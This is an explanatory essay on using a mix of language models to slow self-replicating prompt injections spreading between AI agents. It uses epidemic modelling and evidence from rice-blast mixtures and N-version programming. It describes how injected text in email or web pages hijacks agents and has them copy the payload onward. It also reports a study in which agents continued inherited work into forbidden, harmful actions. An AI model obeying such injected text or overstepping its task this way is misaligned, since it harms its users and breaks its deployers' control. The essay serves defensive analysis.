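# Model diversity as protection against spreading exploits, and the record of correlated failures in N-version systems

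## Could a mix of models protect a population of agents?

Model diversity, as a security measure, means running a population of AI assistants on several language models instead of one. A single disease can destroy a field of near-identical plants, and computer security specialists have long warned of a similar risk in offices where every machine has the same operating system. The assistants inside one organisation usually run on one model too, and since 2024 researchers have built malicious texts that make one assistant pass them to the next. A text that takes over one of these assistants may then take over all of them. A mix of models might slow or stop such a text, depending on how differently the models fail and how many others each compromised assistant reaches.

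### How a message takes over an assistant and travels on

An agent is a language model that reads outside material and acts through tools such as email, files or a browser. An email assistant, for example, reads whatever email arrives and can search the mailbox, write replies and send them. The agent in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) views web pages and clicks and types in the user's own browser. Before an agent reads any of this material, its deployer gives the model standing instructions, called the system prompt.

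Suppose a stranger sends the mailbox a message with a few sentences addressed to the assistant rather than its owner. The model receives the system prompt, the owner's request and the stranger's message as text, with no hard boundary between the words it should obey and the rest. If it follows the stranger's sentences, the assistant may send out private mail or delete files. This is a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material an agent reads that make it act for the attacker. The text that carries the injection is called the payload. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives the example of an attacker who plants instructions on a website and waits for someone's AI to visit it during a task.

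A self-spreading payload also makes the agent pass it on. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built one for applications that exchange messages (*Here Comes The AI Worm*, 2024), and OpenAI has since found others with an automated attacker it uses to test its own models. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes one of OpenAI's examples, which is similar to the mailbox example above. A user asks the agent to answer an email, and the hidden instruction has it append the whole original message to the reply. The reply then contains the payload, and if the recipient's own assistant reads it, the cycle can start again. OpenAI saw this only in simulation, and its published examples show a single agent copying the payload, not a chain of agents.

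An attacker can't reach most agents directly, so an attack has to spread from agent to agent to influence them. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that only a few agents in an organisation deal with the outside world, while those further in may have wider access and more responsibility. The researchers got ideas and goals to spread through small groups of agents, and they rate the danger as real but limited for now.

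Developers mainly defend agents by training the model to ignore injected instructions and by adding a filter, a separate program or model that checks what an agent reads or writes and blocks suspected attacks. The training has clearly helped. In July 2026 OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its most robust model yet and reported a sixfold cut in failures on its hardest benchmark of direct prompt injections. But some failures remain, and an attacker can send many messages. In a December 2025 post quoted by Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It therefore matters what happens after the first agent is compromised, and that depends more on the population than on any one model.

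### Herd protection and the reproduction number

An infection can die out in a population where many people could still catch it, if those who carry it meet too few of them. Epidemiologists call this effect herd protection. Every member of the population faces a lower risk because enough of the others do not pass the infection on.

Whether a mix of models can protect a population of agents depends on the reproduction number, R. This is the average number of other agents that one compromised agent compromises early in an outbreak. If R is 2.4, ten compromised agents lead to 24 more, those to about 58, and those to about 138. If R is below 1, each generation is smaller than the last and the spread dies out.

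Suppose a share p of the population is immune and agents exchange messages at random. Each compromised agent sends out as many copies as before, but only a fraction 1 − p of the recipients can be compromised, so the average number of agents it compromises drops from R to R × (1 − p). That product is below 1 when p is greater than 1 − 1/R. If R is 2.4, the threshold is 1 − 1/2.4, or about 58%. *Herd Immunity*, a 2011 review by Fine, Eames and Heymann, traces this result to work by Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975.

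The threshold rises quickly with R. For measles, with an R of about 15, the educational website History of Vaccines puts it at 93%. It could be higher for agents. *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025) reports that in a test population of email assistants, each compromised assistant compromised 20 more within one to three days. An R of 20 would require 95% immunity. The experiment was designed to show that spread is possible, so its result is not a forecast for real offices, but it does show that an R of 2.4 is not a cautious assumption.

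In a mixed population, agents on other models would be immune if the payload fails on those models. Most of the appeal is that nobody would have to discover the payload or write a defence against it first. But an even split between two models would not stop a payload with an R of 2.4. The average would fall to 1.2, which is still high enough for the payload to keep spreading among the half it can infect.

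Fine and colleagues stress that herd protection comes only from a vaccine's effect on transmission, and the same condition applies to agents. A vaccine that prevented illness but left people just as infectious would protect only the person who took it. Similarly, a model that declines to delete its user's files but quotes the whole poisoned message in its reply protects its own user while still passing on the payload. Herd protection depends on whether agents copy the payload, and a test that records only whether an agent did the harmful thing can miss that.

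The other condition is random mixing. Fine and colleagues note that clusters of unvaccinated people, such as religious communities that refuse vaccines and mix mostly among themselves, remain vulnerable to outbreaks even when vaccination coverage in the wider population is high. Agents are likely to cluster too. A company that buys one model for all its staff creates a group of identical assistants that frequently write to one another. Other companies' use of different models would do little to protect them.

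### The case against monoculture

In computing, a monoculture is a population whose members run the same software or model and so share its weaknesses. The word comes from farming. In *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, Geer writes that the computer scientist Stephanie Forrest was probably the first to use it this way, at a workshop in Boston in 1997.

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues made the best-known statement of the argument six years later, in *CyberInsecurity* (2003). They argued that Microsoft's near-monopoly on desktop operating systems left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks at the same time. They wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy and to avoid uniform operating systems "for reasons just as reasonable and obvious as avoiding monoculture in farming" (quoted by the digital rights network EDRi). Geer's employer, the security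 firm @stake, dismissed him over the paper.

The comparison with farming explains why a uniform population is vulnerable, but not how different two members must be for an attack on one to fail on the other. For language models, the second question is harder. Models from rival companies may have been trained on much of the same internet text, whereas rival operating systems may share little code.

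Uniformity can also do harm without an attacker. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when several decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than the judgement each of them used before. This can happen without any unexpected shock.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same list of candidates. A firm can rank the candidates itself or use a somewhat more accurate ranking from an outside vendor. If both use the vendor, the firm that hires second takes the next name on a ranking with the same mistakes, instead of using its own independent ranking. They show that, under two conditions on how rankings err, there is always a level of vendor accuracy at which each firm gains by using the vendor whatever the other does, even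 though both would hire better people on average if neither used it.

This result describes how a monoculture comes about, but it doesn't address whether an attack carries over from one model to another. Every deployer sensibly picks the best model available, and the population ends up uniform without anyone having wanted that. Vaccination has a related problem, which Fine and colleagues discuss under the heading of freeloaders: everyone shares in the herd protection, but the cost and inconvenience fall on those who take the vaccine. An organisation that ran a less familiar model for the sake of variety would be in the same position.

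Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that a single adversarial prompt can trigger every agent in a system at once. They describe a shared base model as the status quo, since using several models costs more and is less convenient to maintain. In their hypothetical example, five fraud-detection agents are all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find wording that the base model misreads, all five agents miss the fraud, and the system reports high confidence because the agents agree.

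Reid and colleagues also raise the main doubt about the remedy. Models with different names often have the same basic design, similar training methods and overlapping training data, such as Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages. Someone who buys models from three companies may therefore get less variety than they expect.

### N-version programming, an older attempt

Engineers tried to make software safer through variety long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write programs to the same specification without consulting each other. The programs run side by side, and a voting mechanism takes the majority answer. The method appealed to people who build systems that must not fail, such as aircraft.

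If two programs each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, both will fail together on only one input in a million. A coincident failure occurs when two or more versions fail on the same input. If the versions tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, coincident failures will be far more common than one in a million. Researchers have been testing whether versions fail independently since a large experiment in 1986.

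The record of N-version systems is relevant to agents because the case for mixing language models relies on the same inference, that systems made by different people will fail in different places. Researchers could test this inference on separately written programs by running huge numbers of inputs and counting how often the programs failed together. Anyone who proposes a mix of language models should know the results.

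A population of agents differs from an N-version system in two ways, one that makes diversity more useful and one that makes it less so. A system that votes needs most of its versions to be right on every input that matters. A population of agents takes no vote and needs only enough members that do not pass the payload on, so it might benefit from a degree of diversity that would be too low for flight software. However, flight software gets its inputs from the weather and the pilot, not from someone trying to defeat every version, whereas an attacker can test payloads on several models beforehand and send the one that works on most of them.

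### Three claims behind the hope

The case for mixing models rests on three claims: different models fail on different inputs, an exploit for one model therefore fails on others, and this reduces transmission enough to stop the spread. People who argue for diversity tend to treat these as one claim, but each needs its own evidence, because the first could be true without the second, and the second without the third.

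Models may fail on the same inputs through ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. One can measure the overlap in ordinary mistakes by giving many models the same questions and counting how often they are wrong together. Shared training data is a reason to expect a good deal of overlap.

The inference from shared errors to shared exploits is weaker than the word "therefore" suggests. Two models could get different exam questions wrong and still both obey the same hidden instruction, since their developers trained them to follow instructions in text. Conversely, models that share many ordinary errors might resist each other's payloads if a payload depends on some quirk of the model on which the attacker developed it. The only way to settle this is to test whether attacks that worked on one model also work on another.

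Whether a mix of models could stop an outbreak also depends on how much it reduces transmission. Fine and colleagues give the threshold for a partly effective vaccine. If it cuts transmission by a proportion E, the share of people who must have it rises to (1 − 1/R)/E. With R at 2.4 and a vaccine that halves transmission, the formula gives about 117%, so even vaccinating everybody would not be enough, because each case would still infect 1.2 others on average. Similarly, if a payload succeeded half as often on other models, the mixture would slow the outbreak and give people more time to notice it and shut agents down, but the payload would keep spreading until they did.

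## How variety changes the spread of an exploit

The simplest case is a payload whose wording stays the same as it passes between agents. Its spread depends on how many agents read it from each compromised agent, which models those readers run on, and how often the payload works on each model.

### The reproduction number in a mixed population

Let c be the number of other agents that read the payload from one compromised agent before someone shuts that agent down. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the shares of the population on each model, and q₁, q₂ and so on the probabilities that a single reading compromises an agent on that model. If agents exchange messages at random, c × s₁ of the readers run on the first model, and the payload compromises c × s₁ × q₁ of them. Adding up the models gives

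R = c × (s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + …)

The bracket is the payload's average success probability across the population. A mix of models works on the bracket and leaves c alone.

A small experiment fits this multiplication well. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, planted a false claim in one of six copies of the model grok-4.3 and counted how many of its neighbours adopted it. On average, 0.67 neighbours adopted the claim when each agent had two neighbours, 1.33 when each had four, and 1.67 when each had five. The share that adopted it stayed at one third, so adoptions rose only because agents had more neighbours. A false claim is milder than a prompt injection, but it spreads by the same route.

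The success probability can differ widely between models. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) gave agents half-finished work that was already heading for a forbidden action and told them to continue. Across four model set-ups, the agents caused harm in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. Continuing inherited work is different from following an instruction hidden in an email, but with c at 4, success rates in that range would put R between 1.6 and 3.8.

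The formula does not include the sender's model because compromised agents pass on identical text to the same cross-section of the population, whichever model they run on, and so compromise the same number of others on average. The sender's model affects whether the payload compromises the sender in the first place.

This is true only if all models pass the payload on equally often. Suppose instead that a compromised agent on the first model exposes c₁ others, one on the second model c₂, and so on. Models that fall easily make up more than their share of the newly compromised agents, so their forwarding habits count for more:

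R = s₁q₁c₁ + s₂q₂c₂ + …

Suppose a population is split evenly between two models, one that falls for the payload 90% of the time and one that falls for it 30% of the time. If the first exposes seven others and the second exposes one, R is 3.3. If the first exposes one and the second exposes seven, R is 1.5. The average success probability is 0.6 and the average number of contacts is 4 in both cases, so measuring only those averages would miss the difference. A model that obeys the payload but never copies it has a c of zero and adds nothing to R.

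### How many models it takes

An attacker usually writes a payload for one model. The payload succeeds on that model with probability q and on any other model with probability t × q, where t is the transfer ratio. If t is 0, the payload works on no other model, and if t is 1, it works equally well on all of them. Real payloads will have a different ratio for each pair of models, so a single t is a simplification.

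With m equally common models, 1/m of the readers run the targeted model and the remaining (m − 1)/m run something else. If all of them forward equally often,

R = cq × [1/m + t(m − 1)/m] = cq × [t + (1 − t)/m]

If everyone ran the targeted model, R would equal cq. Adding models shrinks (1 − t)/m towards zero but leaves t unchanged, so R stays above cqt. If t is greater than 1/(cq), R therefore stays above 1, and no number of models will stop the payload.

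If c is 4 and q is 0.6, a population running one model has an R of 2.4, and the critical transfer ratio is 1/2.4, or about 0.42. With three models, R falls to 0.8 if the payload works on only one of them, and the outbreak dies out. If the payload works half as well on the other two, R is 1.6 and the outbreak grows.

| Transfer ratio t | R with two models | R with three | R with ten | Fewest models that bring R below 1 |
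|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 1.32 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 1.44 | 1.12 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 0.89 | 7 |
| 0.4 | 1.68 | 1.44 | 1.10 | 37 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 1.60 | 1.32 | no number is enough |

A large organisation could realistically buy three or four models, but not 37. So in practice, the mix in this example works if t is below about 0.2 and fails well before t reaches the theoretical limit.

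The requirements get much harder to meet as the payload gets more infectious. If cq is 20, as in the population of email assistants that Cohen and colleagues tested, the critical transfer ratio is 0.05. Stopping even a payload that worked on only one model would take more than 20 equally common models.

Counting models can also mislead when one of them dominates. If the targeted model has a share s, the formula becomes R = cq × [s + t(1 − s)], and an attacker has a strong reason to target the most common model. If 80% of agents run on one of 21 models and the other twenty have 1% each, then with cq at 2.4, R is 1.92 even if the payload works on none of the others (t = 0). Keeping R below 1 under these conditions requires the most common model's share to be below about 42%, and it hardly matters how the other agents are divided among models.

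### Smaller outbreaks that still spread

Even when R is above 1, an outbreak doesn't compromise everyone. Epidemiologists estimate the total affected with the final-size equation, which works backwards from the end of the outbreak.

Suppose the outbreak ends after compromising a share Z of all agents. Each of them exposed c others at random, so the average agent read the payload cZ times. For an agent on model i, an average of c × qᵢ × Z of those readings would have succeeded, and the chance that none did is e^(−c × qᵢ × Z). The share of agents on model i that end up compromised is therefore

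zᵢ = 1 − e^(−c × qᵢ × Z)

and Z is the average of these shares over the population. The equation has Z on both sides, so one solves it by trying values until the two agree.

With c = 4 and q = 0.6, the payload compromises 88% of agents if they all run the same model. If they are split equally among three models and the transfer ratio is 0.5, it compromises 59% overall, including about 76% of the agents on the model it targets and 51% of those on the other two. In an organisation with 1,000 agents, the mix would spare roughly 290, even though R is 1.6, which is high enough for the payload to keep spreading early on.

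The mix also slows the spread, which leaves more time to respond. The number of newly compromised agents grows a thousandfold in about eight generations at an R of 2.4 and in about fifteen at 1.6.

Lowering R also makes an exploit more likely to die out by chance. Niu and colleagues simulated the spread of a false claim among 32 agents, 500 times for each setting, and counted a run as an outbreak if the claim took hold in at least seven of them. That happened in 58% of runs when R was 2.4, in 27% when it was about 1.3 and in 5% when it was 0.64. In a group this small, the risk of an outbreak doesn't drop suddenly at an R of 1, so lowering R helps whether it starts above or below 1.

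The final-size figures assume that each reading of the payload is an independent chance of infection, so an agent that ignores it three times may still obey it the fourth time. This may not hold for language models. Their answers to the same text do vary, but an agent's system prompt and tools stay the same between messages, so it may resist a given payload every time. If each agent either always obeys the payload or never does, the single-model outbreak reaches 53% of agents and the mixed one 26%. R is the same under both assumptions because it describes the early stage, when hardly any agents have read the payload twice.

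The experiment with grok-4.3 gives slight support to the second assumption. Niu and colleagues let the spread run its full course on 12 of their 36 tasks. When every agent was linked to every other, a third of the other agents ended up adopting the false claim, the same share that had adopted it on first exposure across all 36 tasks. But this evidence is slim, since it comes from only 12 tasks and six copies of one model.

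### Who writes to whom

This assumes that agents mix at random, and agents inside one company probably don't. Suppose two models are equally common, the payload works on only one of them, and a share w of each agent's contacts are with agents on the same model. The payload can spread only through those contacts, so R = cqw. With random mixing, w is 0.5 and R is 1.2. If w is 0.9, R is 2.16, close to the 2.4 of a population with no variety.

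Under the final-size equation, with an R of 2.16, the payload takes over about 84% of the agents on the targeted model, or 42% of the whole population. With random mixing, it would have reached 31% of them, or 16% of the whole. A clustered mix therefore still protects everyone on the other model, as long as the payload fails there, but it gives almost no herd protection to the companies on the targeted model.

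The opposite policy is to give neighbours different models. Mathematicians call this problem graph colouring, where each point in a network is assigned a colour so that no two linked points match. *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a survey, describes how computer scientists adapted it as a defence by treating machines as the points and software versions as the colours.

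In *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, O'Donnell and Sethu (2004) designed several methods for machines to choose their own software this way. They simulated these methods on a network reconstructed from their university's email logs. Because the network's links are real patterns of who writes to whom, the study is an unusually close precedent for email assistants. Hybrids that combined several assignment strategies withstood attack better than any single strategy.

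A year later the same researchers compared planned placement with random placement in *Software Diversity as a Defense against Viral Propagation* (O'Donnell and Sethu, 2005). They measured the epidemic threshold, which is how infectious malicious code has to be before it can keep spreading. They found that placing different software at random across a network raised the threshold, and that using an algorithm to choose the placement raised it further. The motive in O'Donnell's doctoral thesis, *Security through network-wide diversity assignment*, is that few programs do the same job while being truly different inside, so a defender has to get as much protection as possible from a handful of them. Buyers of language models face much the same shortage.

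How much good placement adds depends, again, on the transfer ratio. Imagine two models placed so perfectly that agents only ever write to agents on the other one. If t is zero, the payload compromises its first victim and gets no further. If t is above zero, it alternates: an easy step onto the model it targets, then a harder step onto the other. Two steps multiply the outbreak by cq × cqt, so the average growth per step is

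R = cq × √t

With cq at 2.4 and t at 0.1, perfect placement gives an R of 0.76, against 1.32 for the same two models placed at random, so the outbreak dies out instead of growing. With t at 0.5, perfect placement gives 1.70 against 1.80, a gain that hardly justifies the effort. Placement can make up for having too few models, but it helps little when the models share the same weakness.

Models can rarely be placed so that no two linked agents share one. In a team of ten agents who all write to one another, this would take ten models. With three models, the best arrangement still leaves 12 of the team's 45 links between agents on the same model, compared with about 15 under random placement.

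A planner also has to know where the links between agents are. Wu and colleagues looked for unintended connections in public systems for testing agents. In one system, software meant to keep two test environments apart had put both on the same default network, so a program in one environment could read fresh data from the other. A plan of which agents talk to each other would have missed that link. Where the links are known and the models are fixed, the 2020 survey describes the alternative of redirecting some of the links and leaving the software unchanged.

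### Agents with very many contacts

The average number of contacts doesn't show how many the busiest agents have. If 99 of every 100 agents have three contacts each and the other, perhaps the assistant on a shared customer-service mailbox, has 103, the average is still four, as in the earlier example. With q at 0.6, using that average again gives an R of 2.4, but this ignores how unevenly the contacts are distributed.

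It is about 17. Every hundred agents have 400 contacts between them, and the busy one accounts for 103 of those, so roughly one message in four goes to it. When it falls, it exposes 103 others. The number that matters is therefore the average over contacts, which gives each agent a weight equal to the number of contacts it has:

(99 × 3 × 3 + 103 × 103) / 400 ≈ 29

Multiplying by 0.6 gives an R of about 17.

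A mix of models multiplies R by t + (1 − t)/m, whatever R was to begin with. For three models and a payload that works on only one of them, the factor is one third. That lowers an R of 2.4 to 0.8, below the threshold of 1 needed for sustained spread, but it lowers an R of 17 only to nearly 6. Even with no transfer between models, a population with an R of 17 would need about eighteen models to get below 1.

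The calculation assumes that an agent that writes to many others also reads messages from many others, as shared mailboxes, help desks and scheduling assistants do. An assistant that sends out a newsletter but reads little incoming mail is less dangerous because the payload seldom reaches it.

Niu and colleagues' analysis suggests another remedy, which is to limit how many exposures each agent can cause. If every link carries the same amount of traffic, R in their model grows with a measure of the network that is never lower than the average number of links per agent, and highly connected agents raise it. But if each sender has a fixed budget of exposures to divide among its contacts, R is the success probability times the budget, whatever the shape of the network. In the example, a limit of four exposures per compromised agent would reduce R from 17 to 2.4, at which point three models might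 again be enough to stop the spread. The limit would have to apply to how many agents read the payload, so a help desk could answer only four customers, too few to be useful. A cap on unusual bursts of outgoing messages would still provide some of the same protection.

### Rice fields in Yunnan

The best-known success of this kind of defence comes from farming, on a scale no test with agents has approached. Rice blast is a fungal disease that destroys the plant's flowering heads. Farmers in Yunnan, in south-western China, grew hybrid rice that mostly resisted the disease alongside sticky (glutinous) rice that sold for a good price but was easily infected. Some sprayed susceptible varieties with fungicide as many as eight times a season.

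Zhu Youyong's team at Yunnan Agricultural University and the International Rice Research Institute published the trial in *Nature* in 2000 and described it again in a symposium volume, *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001). In 1998 farmers planted mixtures on all 812 hectares of rice fields in five townships. They kept the hybrid rice at its normal spacing and added one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid. In 1999 the trial grew to 3,342 hectares in ten townships, and some farmers planted six rows of hybrid rice instead of four.

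At three sites in each township, the researchers divided a field into three plots: the mixture, the glutinous variety alone and the hybrid alone. They measured the disease by the percentage of dead branches in the flowering heads. In 1998, blast on the glutinous rice was 94% to 99% less severe in the mixture than where it grew alone, and the 1999 results were similar. Blast on the resistant hybrids was also less severe in the mixture, by 1% to 25% in 1998 and by an average of 59% in 1999. By then the farmers needed no fungicide on the leaves. Rice Today, the institute's magazine, reports an 89% gain in the yield of glutinous rice.

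The side-by-side plots strengthen the design because all three had the same soil, weather and farmer. But spores could drift between them, and the single-variety plots were in an area of mixed fields, which probably made the mixture look less effective than it was.

The layout mattered as much as the variety. In 1997 the team first tried planting different varieties in adjacent small fields, but the susceptible fields fell badly ill. Farmers elsewhere in the same county changed the design, drawing on a local habit of planting glutinous rice between rows of hybrid rice, and their version worked. Because of the clustering problem, the same two kinds of rice gave little protection in separate blocks but a great deal in alternating rows. In the same volume, the plant pathologist Christopher Mundt writes that theory also predicts that mixtures lose effectiveness as plants of one variety clump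 together.

A 1969 model of simple mixtures predicts that the growth rate of disease depends on the logarithm of the share of susceptible plants, and Mundt reports that experiments on several cereal diseases have confirmed this. These results support the formula for R, which implies the same relation when t is zero. R is then proportional to the susceptible share, and an outbreak that multiplies by R in each generation grows at a rate set by the logarithm of R.

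The trial worked at least partly because the fungus specialises. Liao, Huang and colleagues collected 214 samples of the fungus from terraces in Yunnan where farmers have grown two subspecies of rice, indica and japonica, side by side for centuries (*Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus*, 2016). Samples from japonica plants almost all belonged to one genetic group. In the laboratory, strains from that group infected japonica rice but rarely indica. The researchers propose that similar specialisation partly explains the result of the 1998 trial, which paired a japonica variety with indica hybrids.

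They also found out why the strains specialise. The fungus releases proteins that weaken a plant's general defences. Indica varieties from the terraces carry many resistance genes, each of which recognises a particular protein and stops the infection. Of 14 such proteins the researchers tested for, strains from japonica rice had about 12 on average and strains from indica rice between six and seven. A large set of proteins helps the fungus overcome japonica's strong general defences, but makes it more likely that one of indica's resistance genes will recognise a protein and stop the infection.

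A payload may not have this limitation. If it consists of plain instructions that look like part of the agent's job and it works on one model, there is no particular reason to expect another model to detect it. Only a payload that relies on a quirk of one model would resemble the specialised fungus, and the attacker chooses which kind to send.

Even in rice, the specialisation went only one way. Strains from indica plants could infect japonica rice in the laboratory, though they did less damage there. So the transfer ratio between two hosts can be near zero in one direction and well above it in the other. The same could be true of two language models. A payload written for the better-defended model might also work on the weaker one, but not the reverse. Mixing the two models would then stop only the payload written for the weaker one.

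Mixing the varieties in Yunnan also kept the glutinous rice drier, which probably reduced blast independently of specialisation. The glutinous plants stood 35 to 40 centimetres taller than the hybrids, so in the mixture their heads were in drier air. *Panicle blast and canopy moisture in rice cultivar mixtures* (Zhu, Fang and colleagues, 2005) reports the humidity at eight in the morning over two seasons. It reached 100% on an average of 20 days in fields of glutinous rice alone and on about two days in the mixtures. Dew covered 84% of the leaf area in the glutinous fields and 36% in the mixtures. Blast thrives on wet leaves, and the team concluded that the drier leaves were probably a substantial cause of the improvement. Agents have no equivalent of this drying effect, so the 94% figure overstates what variety alone can do.

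Farmers also have to respond as the fungus evolves. A mixture favours any strain that can grow on several of its varieties. Mundt writes that neither models nor experiments have settled how quickly such strains appear, although the limited field observations showed no rapid rise. *The variety mixture strategy assessed in a G × G experiment* found two rice varieties that should work well together because their defences differ. Before anyone planted them together, its researchers wanted to know whether the fungus could evolve to overcome both. In Niigata, Japan, farmers planted a mixture of closely related blast-resistant lines on 94,000 hectares in 2005. Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues (2022), in *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines*, describe how the region monitors which strains of the fungus are present and changes the seed mixture to match.

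A fungus takes seasons of mutation and selection to evolve a strain that can overcome the resistance of several crop varieties, so growers have time to notice it developing. An attacker who tests drafts of an exploit on several models might need only an afternoon to find one that works on all of them.

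## The Knight–Leveson experiment and later tests of N-version programs

Engineers put N-version programming into safety-critical equipment before anyone had properly tested its main assumption, that separately written programs fail independently. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and Swedish State Railways used two programs to run signals and points around Gothenburg. If the railway's programs disagreed, the signals turned red. The usual reliability calculations relied on the independence assumption. Knight and Leveson ran the first experiment large enough to test it, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

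### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The programming problem, which came from an aerospace company, was to write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 points from a radar, tests them against 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. One condition is whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. Ambiguities in the wording had turned up in an earlier study that used the same problem with three programs, so Knight and Leveson rewrote the specification before giving it to anyone.

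Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all in Pascal. The researchers told them not to discuss the work with each other and answered questions only by email. Each student received 15 sample inputs with the correct outputs for debugging. Each finished program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases differed for each program because a common test would have removed the same faults from every program and hidden some of the overlap the experiment was meant to measure.

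The programs that passed then ran on one million random inputs. Each input represented an unusual event on the radar, and Knight and Leveson estimated that a million would correspond to about twenty years of use. For each input, a program had to produce the launch decision and 240 intermediate values, all true or false. It failed if it crashed or if any of these 241 results differed from the output of a reference program, which had already been through several million test cases. This standard is strict because a program could get one intermediate value wrong and still make the right launch decision.

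### How often the programs failed together

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%.

Two or more programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases. Exactly two failed in 551 of these cases, and at least three failed in the other 704. In two cases, eight programs failed.

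Some coincident failures would happen by chance even if the programs failed independently. Version 3 failed on 2,297 of the million inputs and version 20 on 936, so if their failures were independent, they would fail together on 2,297 × 936 / 1,000,000 inputs, or about two. They failed together on 325. The same calculation for all 351 pairs of programs, with a small correction for inputs on which more than two fail, gives about 127 inputs on which two or more should fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, gives the same number. The actual count was ten times as high. The gap is much wider for three or more programs, which failed together on 704 inputs when independent failures would produce fewer than one such input in the whole experiment.

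Knight and Leveson turned this comparison into a formal test. If program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

They calculated the chance that exactly one fails, P₁, in a similar way. The chance that two or more fail is then P = 1 − P₀ − P₁. Over n inputs, the number of coincident failures K should be close to nP, and the test measures the difference in standard deviations:

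z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

A z above 2.33 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Knight and Leveson got 100.51.

Programs from different universities also failed on the same inputs, which similar teaching at one university would not explain. Virginia's version 8 failed on 323 inputs, and California's version 20 failed on all of them. Virginia's version 7 failed on 71 inputs, all of which also broke two of the California programs. The overlap was often lopsided, as it was with the strains of rice blast. Only about a third of the inputs that broke version 20 also broke version 8.

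These results are less discouraging for a population of agents than the z score makes them seem. Knight and Leveson's counts add up to 18,962 individual failures, and in about 80% of them the program failed alone. On average, an input that broke one program had a 1.8% chance of breaking any given other program. That is about 35 times the chance expected if the programs failed independently, but if the transfer ratio between language models were as low as 0.018, three equally common models would be enough to stop a payload with an R of 2.4.

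Averages over random inputs, however, are a poor guide to the worst input an attacker could find. An attacker who could search the million inputs would pick one of the two that made eight programs fail. In a population split equally among the 27 programs, that input would work on 30% of members. If each compromised member exposed four others, R would be about 1.2 and the attack would keep spreading, whereas an average failure-causing input would give an R of about 0.2.

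### The mistakes behind the failures

One of the shared mistakes was in basic geometry. The programs had to decide whether three radar points lie on a straight line. A programmer can do this by treating one point as the corner of an angle and measuring the angle between the other two. The points are in line if the angle is zero, which puts the other two on the same side of the corner, or if it is 180 degrees, which puts them on opposite sides. More than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case.

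The specification did not cause this mistake. One affected program failed on 231 inputs because of the mistake and another on only 37, since the rest of their code differed. The first program also failed on every input that made the second fail.

Another mistake, made in four of the programs, seldom caused them to fail together. Their programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. The mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times.

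In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) traced the failures back to the code and found pairs of apparently different mistakes that tended to make programs fail on the same inputs. They attributed this to special cases that are awkward to handle in several parts of the solution at once. Mathematical models of coincident failure make this idea precise. A list of each program's faults would therefore have been a poor guide to which programs failed together.

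The choice of problem probably made the overlap worse. In *Review of Software Design Diversity*, Bishop (1995) describes an effect called error masking. If a program combines many conditions with "or", the result is true when any one of them is true, so a mistake in one condition shows only when all the others are false. Unrelated mistakes in two programs will therefore show on the same inputs. The missile problem contains many such steps. According to Bishop's analysis, masking can multiply coincident failures by ten or even a hundred, and the problem could be something of a worst case. Since the programs failed together ten times as often as expected, masking might explain a large part of the excess, though not the shared geometry mistakes.

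### The critics and the reply

The experiment started a bitter dispute. Nearly all the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), which quotes the objections and answers them one by one.

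The critics mainly argued that the students had not done N-version programming. Avizienis called their work a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed his published definition, which was to write the versions independently. Their programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment, although they conceded that the UCLA test cases may have been unusually hard.

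Joseph and others objected that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed, but said that the students had already tested their own programs and that the acceptance test served only to confirm that a program was fit for the experiment. They also doubted that more testing would have helped. A study by Shimeall and Leveson had found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults behind correlated failures. Knight and Leveson thought this made sense, because people who write tests are likely to overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

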